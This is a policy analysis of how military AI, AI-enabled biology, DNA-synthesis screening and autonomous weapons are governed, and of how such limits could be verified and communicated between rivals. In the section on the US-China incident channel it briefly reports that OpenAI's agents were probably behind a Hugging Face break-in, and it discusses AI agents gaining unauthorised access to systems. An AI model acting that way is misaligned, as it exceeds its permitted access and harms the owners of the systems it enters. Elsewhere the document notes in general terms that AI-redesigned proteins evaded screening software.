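The 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed certain practices, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as stronger. Suppliers must run every order above a set length through a screening program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.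 New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified program has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. Older benchtop machines stay in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University complains in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but considers parts of it too vague to stop a determined buyer. NIST has to write the standards and test the screening programs only if it has the money.

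The Congressional Research Service notes that suppliers and their customers must comply with the policy, but the developers of design tools and the AI models behind them do not necessarily have to. The policy is a better defence against a lone criminal than against a state, which can make its own DNA.

Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend mandatory screening beyond federally funded research. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees unusual agreement on such legislation among both parties and much of the industry. She also expects American rules to spread abroad, because foreign suppliers will want access to the US market.

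### What Congress took from the biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, published its final report in April 2025. It warned that China was pulling ahead and urged the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years. The commission mainly wanted to speed up biotechnology, but it also backed screening DNA orders, as the campaign group ARI (2026) noted in arguing for a screening law.

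Congress has enacted part of this agenda, but has so far done more to regulate the Pentagon's biotechnology suppliers than its use of biotechnology. The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act includes a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from certain foreign biotechnology companies. The commission had asked for such a measure. Mandatory screening had not passed by mid-November 2026, and the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad powers to regulate AI in biology.

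### Does the Pentagon have a rule on design tools?

The general rules on military AI do not set conditions for biological design tools. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and a program that predicts the shape of a protein isn't one. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention biology. NSM-25, the 2024 White House memorandum it replaced, had made the Commerce Department responsible for voluntary tests of AI models for biological and other risks.

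Directive 2060.01 still requires the Pentagon to review its programmes for compliance with arms control treaties, whatever software a project uses. A reviewer could ask the threat-assessment team why it wants to make ten versions of the virus and whether five would do. But a treaty review is a poor substitute for a rule on the tools, because it would not specify which data a laboratory may train a model on, who may copy the model or who must approve a search for more dangerous designs.

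A military service or a single laboratory may have an instruction on these points, and NSPM-11's classified annex may cover them too. Their absence from the general rules therefore doesn't prove that the Pentagon lets its scientists use design tools as they like.

### The case for wider use

The main argument for military use of AI in biology is speed. Troops can encounter a disease that no existing medicine treats, and each week that a design tool cuts from the search for a treatment could save lives. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists faster drug discovery and better vaccine design among the benefits of combining AI with biology. It also wants the United States to keep its lead over rivals.

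Detection is a less risky use because an AI program can flag an unusual cluster of fevers on a ship without designing anything. *OUR PICKS*, Homeland Security Newswire's digest of November stories, mentions a company called Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If so, the model would suit a field hospital.

AI could also help with attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists infected 22 people and killed five, and the FBI did not close its investigation until 2010. A government that could identify an attacker within weeks would be better able to deter attacks and less likely to retaliate against the wrong country. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on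 Biodefense, a group of former senior officials, calls for investment in attribution, disease surveillance and countermeasures. It also accepts that AI might design agents that defeat today's attribution methods.

The clearest figures are for manufacturing. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to a largely automated laboratory, though people still had to keep it running. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients over six rounds. The cost of the ingredients for a gram of a standard test protein fell about 40%, from $698 to $422, according to the Hindustan Times. A military that could make medicines near the fighting would depend less on foreign factories, but going from a cheaper test protein to an approved drug would take much more work.

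### The case against

Rivals may not believe that the work is protective. If the Pentagon built a secret model to predict how future pathogens might defeat vaccines, Russia or China could reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon planned to make those pathogens, and might start similar work to protect itself. American officials would then see the foreign programme as evidence of bad intent. Both governments could end up knowing much more about making biological weapons, even if neither wanted one.

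Leaks are a greater danger with AI models than with most laboratory material. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, so the theft may be harder to notice than a missing vial. The copy also doesn't have to be kept alive, as the contents of a vial do, and nobody can recall it. The most dangerous leak would be of a model that a military had trained on its own threat studies, because those data may exist nowhere else.

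AI may also make it easier for people outside government to misuse biology. Sandbrink (2023) distinguished between language models, which could help many more people attempt this, and biological design tools, which would extend what experts can already do. The distinction is still useful, although language models can now operate specialised tools for their users. If an armed force funded better design tools and published them, it would help vaccine makers everywhere, but also the few experts who wanted to make a weapon.

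These objections apply much more strongly to some uses than to others. A program that detects fevers gives rivals little reason for alarm and would be of little use to a thief. A model that ranks ways to defeat a vaccine raises all three problems, even when its users are honest.

### What the evidence shows

Only one randomised trial has tested whether language models help novices do relevant laboratory work. In the trial, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little experience a set of practical tasks in a laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

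Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the result is compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about whether they had a modest one.

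According to Homeland Security Newswire, researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This hindered the novices, as did their lack of hands-on skill. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and the trial studied beginners, whereas a military laboratory employs experts who would notice bad advice and make better use of good advice.

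Developers' own findings raise more concern about experts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has applied its "High" level of biological safeguards to leading models since July 2025 as a precaution. Each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. However, SecureBio reviewed the full chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

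Assessments of specialised design tools quickly go out of date. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could design toxins and other fairly simple structures but not a new virus. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also judged that the AI of its time was far from able to design novel organisms, but warned that this might soon change. In August 2026 the journal Science published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people, and the work could lead to new treatments. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) treats the experiment as a warning sign. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it could design one that harms humans, which is a harder problem.

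Many of the tools are already public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe examined 57 leading biological AI tools in 2025 and put 13 in their most concerning category. More than half of those were fully open, so anyone could download them. A Pentagon rule could control the military's own models and data, but not recall tools that universities have already released.

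In October 2025, another study in Science showed that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers used. The researchers tested this only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared. The system should work this way, but the next person to find a flaw might not report it.

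### Could AI check the convention?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay by advocates of the idea, reports that US diplomats in Geneva have since described specific applications. The system could use data from sources such as scientific papers, public genetic databases and records of equipment purchases.

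Software could help by finding patterns that analysts miss, but a state hiding a weapons programme would keep its results out of public databases. False alarms would also be common. If four of the world's 20,000 relevant laboratories were working on weapons, a system that caught all four but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 204 suspects, 200 of them innocent. Somebody would have to visit them, and the convention has no inspectors.

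Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. According to CBW Events' day-by-day account, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chair opened the group's August 2026 meeting in Geneva by citing reports of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse.

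By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. But the group works by consensus, so no paragraph is final until everyone accepts the whole report. Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions, and in August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. That seems inconsistent with Trump's offer of a verification system, though the administration may want one that doesn't require a new treaty.

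The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it reports to a review conference in 2027. An agreement would create a body to advise on science and technology, another to promote international cooperation, and a further group to discuss verification, but inspections would still be years away. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

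### The four tests

| Instrument | Does it name the use? | Could someone check the condition? | Whom does it bind? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No, but it covers any method of production | Quantity, yes; purpose, hardly | Member states | No |
| Section 175 | No, but it covers any agent, however made | Yes, with evidence of purpose | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A court, if prosecutors bring a case |
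| July 2026 research policy | Yes, mainly to leave computational work alone | Partly; the definitions are vague | Federal agencies and the researchers they fund | Partly |
| November 2026 screening policy | It covers DNA orders, not design tools | Yes | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Yes, if NIST has the money |

The outside panel in the research policy is an improvement on letting a programme judge itself, though it reviews the projects of the agencies that set it up. It must publish a yearly report but may leave out anything that could compromise national security, so military projects are the most likely to be missing. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous. If it audited the team with the 200 designs, it would have to let the project pass, because the policy does not prohibit anything the team did.

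## What have other governments and international bodies agreed?

No treaty deals with military AI in general. Governments have written several voluntary texts about it, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest one, in February 2026. Talks on autonomous weapons will run until 2028, and the participating states have not agreed that the result should be binding. Older agreements that apply to parts of these four fields, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the UN norms on cyber operations, do not mention AI. Judged by the four tests, the voluntary texts name uses of AI reasonably well, but they are not binding and do not provide for outside inspection.

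### The Political Declaration

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a final version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, give each system a well-defined task, test it throughout its life and train staff about automation bias. They also agreed to build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

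The declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers decision support as well as weapons, so it would apply to software that ranks possible targets. But each government decides for itself which uses are high-consequence, and none has to report what it has done. The final text also leaves out nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn or reaffirmed the American endorsement of the declaration. NSPM-11 did not clearly revoke it, since the declaration predates the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced. But American interest has faded. Just Security reported before the February 2026 summit that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits. The declaration is probably best regarded as dormant.

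### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which anyone from ministers to company engineers could attend. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a "Call to Action" that more than 50 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. More than 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China did not.

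The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its "Pathways to Action" on the day, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) noted that this was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported. By July, the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* page listed 45 countries. The list includes Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the other six nuclear-armed states. Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, are also missing.

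The signatories agreed to 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, realistic testing and training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide what to withhold.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each might accept restrictions if its adversaries did too, but fears being the only one to hold back. This explains little of the fall in signatures, because a country that signed gave up almost nothing, though it is a real problem for binding limits. Delegates offered a more convincing reason: some governments were unsure about the future of relations between Washington and Europe and hesitated to sign anything jointly.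 Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, part of the fall in signatures happened because the text was more specific. RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth summit.

### The General Assembly resolutions

Besides its resolution on nuclear command, the UN General Assembly has passed two series of resolutions. The first covers military AI in general. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to 2, that international law applies to AI at every stage of its military use, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later set up informal discussions, with the first meeting due in Geneva in June 2026. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the second. Neither resolution sets a standard of human control that an inspector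 could apply.

The other series, on autonomous weapons, began in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour and 4 against, and has become more demanding. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a call to negotiate an instrument, with 163 states in favour, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This resolution is not binding either. The opponents are few, but they include the states most likely to field these weapons in large numbers.

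### The conventional weapons talks

The opponents have more power in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the detailed talks take place. The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Most of its rules about particular weapons are in separate protocols, on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among others, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol.

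Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. Before the November 2026 review conference, they agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 states favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

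The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Diplomats told The News International that Russian objections about procedure had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled (*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point. The experts previously had to list elements, and now they must write an instrument. But they have put off the hardest question, and any party can still block an answer to it in 2028.

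The Red Cross wants a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ban would cover a drone that hunts for soldiers on its own. A drone that searched a valley for missile launchers might be lawful if its commander limited the area and the time. Orbital interceptors would also fall under the restrictions, because they target missiles. Even a strong protocol would leave out most decision support, and probably cyber agents and unarmed satellites.

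Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would get clearer rules sooner, but without the United States, Russia or Israel. The mine treaty made mines unpopular even with some states that never joined, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because they feel threatened by Russia.

### Two European laws that exclude defence

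The EU's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a company sells an image-recognition program to a police force, the program must meet the Act's requirements, but a version built only for an army is exempt, even if it contains nearly the same code and helps to choose what the army attacks.

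The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but the convention excludes "national defence". Governments had a legal reason to exclude military AI from the EU's rules, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its members, but they have not agreed on a separate European rule to cover it.

### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

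Britain has one of the most detailed national policies on military AI. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI throughout the ministry, from weapons to office software. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval. These requirements are more useful than Directive 3000.09 to someone investigating a decision-support system. The ministry still checks its own compliance, although Parliament can ask questions.

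NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits its members to six principles, including lawfulness, traceability and "governability". Governability means being able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and switch it off. NATO cannot punish a member that ignores the principles. They mainly help allies whose systems must work together. For example, a Dutch officer who receives a target from a German program wants to know how the Germans tested it.

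China's stated positions are less strict than they sound. Since 2018 it has said that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in a 2021 paper it called on states to keep weapons under human control. In 2022 it set out five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, needs no human at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count, as seems to be the intent, a ban would restrict China very little, because few armies would want such a weapon. It would also not cover a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off.

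Russia opposes any new binding rules. It argues that the existing law of war is enough and that governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. It also insists that the discussion stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where Russia can block any result.

### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Even governments that wanted a binding limit would have trouble checking compliance. Arms control inspectors have usually counted large objects. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, Soviet and American inspectors watched the other side destroy missiles that would have taken years to replace. Software isn't a large object, and a state that removes it can quickly reinstall it.

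Two states could agree that their attack drones will fire only after a person approves. An inspector could then visit a base with 1,000 drones and find that all of them require approval. After she leaves, technicians could load software that doesn't require it. If the new file is 500 megabytes and the connection carries 100 megabits a second, each drone would take 40 seconds to update. Ten technicians could finish in a little over an hour, and the drones would look exactly the same.

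An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On her next visit, she could tell whether the drones carried the same file, but not whether they had carried a different one between visits. Legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint. If a team changed its code as fast as the X-62A engineers did, a rival would constantly have to decide whether the latest change was legitimate.

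A modern AI model consists largely of numbers set during training, and specialists often cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave. An inspector would therefore have to test the model as well as read the software. But anyone who can test a rival's targeting model at length can also learn how to fool it, perhaps by finding a paint pattern that makes it mistake a tank for a lorry. A state that allowed such testing to prove it was keeping a promise would be giving away a military advantage.

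Some physical evidence is useful, though mostly for ruling out human approval rather than confirming it. An inspector who found that a drone had no radio link could be sure that nobody approved its individual attacks after takeoff, but finding a link would not show that anyone used it. Large data centres are also visible, so a limit on training the biggest models might be partly checkable. Such a limit would do little to restrict a small program that runs on a chip inside a missile.

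### What rivals could check or share

States have often reduced the risk of war without verifying everything, by using confidence-building measures such as notifications and hotlines. Several of these measures could work for AI.

| Measure | Earlier example | What a rival could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing procedures | Directive 3000.09 | Who must approve a weapon, and on what conditions | Whether officials follow the rule |
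| Inviting observers to exercises | The Vienna Document, for large exercises in Europe | How crews use a system while others watch | How they would use it in war |
| Announcing tests in advance | A 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches | That a launch is not the start of an attack | What software the missile carries |
| Opening an incident channel | The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 | That the other side calls an event an accident | Whether that is true |

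Advance notice is the most promising of these for missile defence. If a state announced a satellite launch a day ahead, the crew of an automatic interceptor system could pause it during the launch. Other states could also verify the notice without inspecting any computers, by checking whether the rocket goes up at the stated time and place.

Records could help after an accident. A military could log what each system detected and who approved its actions, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with a neutral state every day. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents. If a drone later crossed a border by mistake, the military could release that day's log. The fingerprint would show that nobody had changed the log since the deposit, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

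### The US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel

The first formal talks between the United States and China on AI risks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. The two presidents still issued their statement on nuclear launch decisions that November. The Trump administration showed little interest until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems.

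In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two governments gave similar accounts of the announcement. Their accounts diverged after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
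|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control; nothing on military decisions |

The difference over the name matters little, since the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The last row matters more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes only the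 general remark about human control to Xi. Beijing may have accepted the military point and chosen not to publicise it, but it would be hard to hold Beijing to a commitment it has not publicly described.

Bessent's version would go further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war. But it would require only that a human be involved in launching a major operation, so a general could approve a week-long air campaign and let software pick every target. Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, a much stricter rule that automatic missile defences already break. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

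Work on the incident channel has also been slow. The September announcement gave no starting date and did not define an incident or the information to be shared, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the exchange planned for November had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

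In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the planned channel would need each government to first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

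The channel's usefulness to armed forces would depend on the threshold. Under Chan's threshold, an American agent that strayed into a Chinese power company's network and damaged nothing would not trigger a warning, even though that is when Beijing would most need to hear that nobody had ordered an attack. Triolo's threshold would cover this case, but a military would then have to admit to a secret operation, so it would probably demand an exception.

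Another difficulty is that a government may not know promptly that it has an incident to report. OpenAI needed days to find out that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and until then the US government would have had nothing to report. The other government must also be willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had refused to take a call from his American counterpart. There is good reason to keep a channel run by technical staff separate from ministers, because it might stay open when they are not speaking.

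### Consultations among the nuclear powers

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have had their own consultation process since 2009. In January 2022 their leaders jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not mention AI, and no later joint statement by them about AI in nuclear command is publicly known.

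The latest high-level text comes from only three of them. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI either. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

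Britain and France were not part of it, although they have promised more about human control of nuclear weapons than China or Russia has. But the smaller group includes Russia, the only recognised nuclear power with no comparable pledge. If the dialogue takes place, Russia could adopt the statement that the United States and China affirmed in 2024, that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. Russia could do this without admitting inspectors or revealing secrets, and all five recognised nuclear powers would then have made at least that promise.

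## Is waiting for rules more dangerous than deploying without them?

Whether waiting is more dangerous depends on how the AI is used. Waiting is probably the greater danger for tools that patch the Pentagon's own networks, where a mistake does little damage and engineers can learn from it. Deploying early is probably worse for tools that would advise on a nuclear launch, because nobody could learn much from the first serious mistake. In its 2026 strategies, the Pentagon treats slow adoption as the greater risk everywhere, partly because rivals are advancing, but the public evidence on those rivals is mostly about what they want to buy.

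### The argument for speed

Secretary Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, five months before NSPM-11. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals people intend, while officials often use it to mean agreement between offices. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* uses the researchers' meaning. On that reading, Hegseth was accepting that some systems will not do quite what commanders want.

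His orders require the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but under it only the Deputy Secretary may waive its senior review, and it is unclear from the memo whether the board could do so too. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

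The Navy adopted the same ranking of risks in July. Its strategy repeats Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment almost word for word, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The US Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that decisions about risk should move "to the lowest level". DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that an AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, is to approve wartime changes to the rules on deploying AI in advance of any war.

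The case for speed assumes that rivals are advancing and that people learn more from using a system than from writing rules for it beforehand. If a destroyer records the radar signature of a new Iranian drone on Monday and engineers can update every ship by Wednesday, the whole fleet learns from one encounter. With quarterly software updates, the fleet may meet the same drone twenty times unprepared. The Navy's main measure of success is therefore the average time between collecting data and acting on it.

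The third premise is that delay leads to deaths. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao wrote in the strategy's foreword that US naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies this year. Crews under such attacks have good reason to want better software now. But Hegseth's public memo contains no estimate of how many lives faster adoption would save, or in which uses.

### What open sources show about China

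The largest body of evidence comes from purchase notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's military published in 2023 and 2024. The military wanted software to recommend decisions, pick out targets and track American ships and submarines. One request described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

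Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. None was for a major weapon. A request is weak evidence of a capability, since an army that already had the system would have less reason to ask for it. Probasco and her colleagues say they cannot tell which projects worked or whether any unit adopted them. The collection leaves out classified purchases, so it could just as easily understate China's progress.

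Contracts are somewhat better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, spread over 1,560 organisations. Exercises are better still. In this year's exercises, Chinese forces used AI to recognise targets, divide them among weapons and support commanders' decisions, according to a commission that advises Congress on China. The Syrian news agency SANA summarised the commission's annual report, published on 18 November 2026. An exercise shows that soldiers have the equipment, but not how it would perform against an enemy jamming it.

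Press reports can present a capability that a military has requested as one it already has. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) covers a November report by two House committees. The headline is about use, but the procurement records described in the article show the military looking for servers that could run two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

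China also has handicaps. The commission judged Chinese AI chips inferior to American ones and accused Beijing of evading export controls to get the better chips, according to Ta Nea's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). But China may be gaining some of America's advantage. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train military AI. If that is right, faster progress by American companies also helps China, the rival the Pentagon is trying to outpace.

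Evidence is scarcest for nuclear uses. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists Chinese missiles, radars and bombers that may include AI, but it relies heavily on technical journals, news and industry reports because the Chinese government publishes so little.

### What Chinese experts fear

Chinese specialists have many of the same worries as American ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers thought their military was behind the American one. According to CSET's summary, they complained of poor data and weak testing, and feared that unreliable AI would hit friendly troops, kill civilians or escalate a war. The articles are only a rough guide to what Chinese commanders think now, because journal authors do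 not make policy and language models were not yet in wide use.

Each side also seems inclined to exaggerate the other's progress. An earlier CSET study found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, and compared their writing to American talk of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. Many American politicians then believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more in response, although it was already ahead.

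Hegseth says in his memo that the United States already leads in military use of AI. If so, it has time for some testing. A supporter could answer that the lead might disappear, and Probasco and her colleagues do warn that having the best AI companies does not guarantee that the US military will deploy AI better than China's. That is a good reason to keep deploying AI, but it doesn't show that the United States would lose its lead by running a three-month trial.

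### Russia

Much of the public evidence on Russia's military AI comes from the war in Ukraine, where each side examines the other's wrecked drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. Wreckage can prove that a drone carried a computer able to run such software, but it is weaker evidence of how often the software chose a target correctly. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons.

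Little of this bears on Russian nuclear command. Perimeter, the Soviet launch system, is decades old and tells an outsider nothing about modern AI.

The premise about rivals is therefore partly right. China is buying military AI widely and using some of it in exercises, and Russia is probably using some in combat. Open sources do not show that either is ahead of the United States overall. A clear lead by either would matter more for some American decisions than for others. If China deployed better agents for breaking into networks, each month without good defensive tools would do the Pentagon more harm. Chinese leaders taking advice from AI on nuclear strikes would be alarming, but it wouldn't make an American president's AI adviser any more reliable.

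### How early fielding can backfire

A force that fields a system too early can end up weaker. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had barely tested with live warheads. It ran too deep, and its detonators often fired early or failed. Captains complained within weeks, but the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed their aim, and the Navy took nearly two years to fix all the faults. The Navy had limited testing to save money rather than to get ahead of a rival, but the crews still went to war with a bad weapon. The episode also weakens the second premise, because combat experience taught the Navy very little until someone believed the captains' reports.

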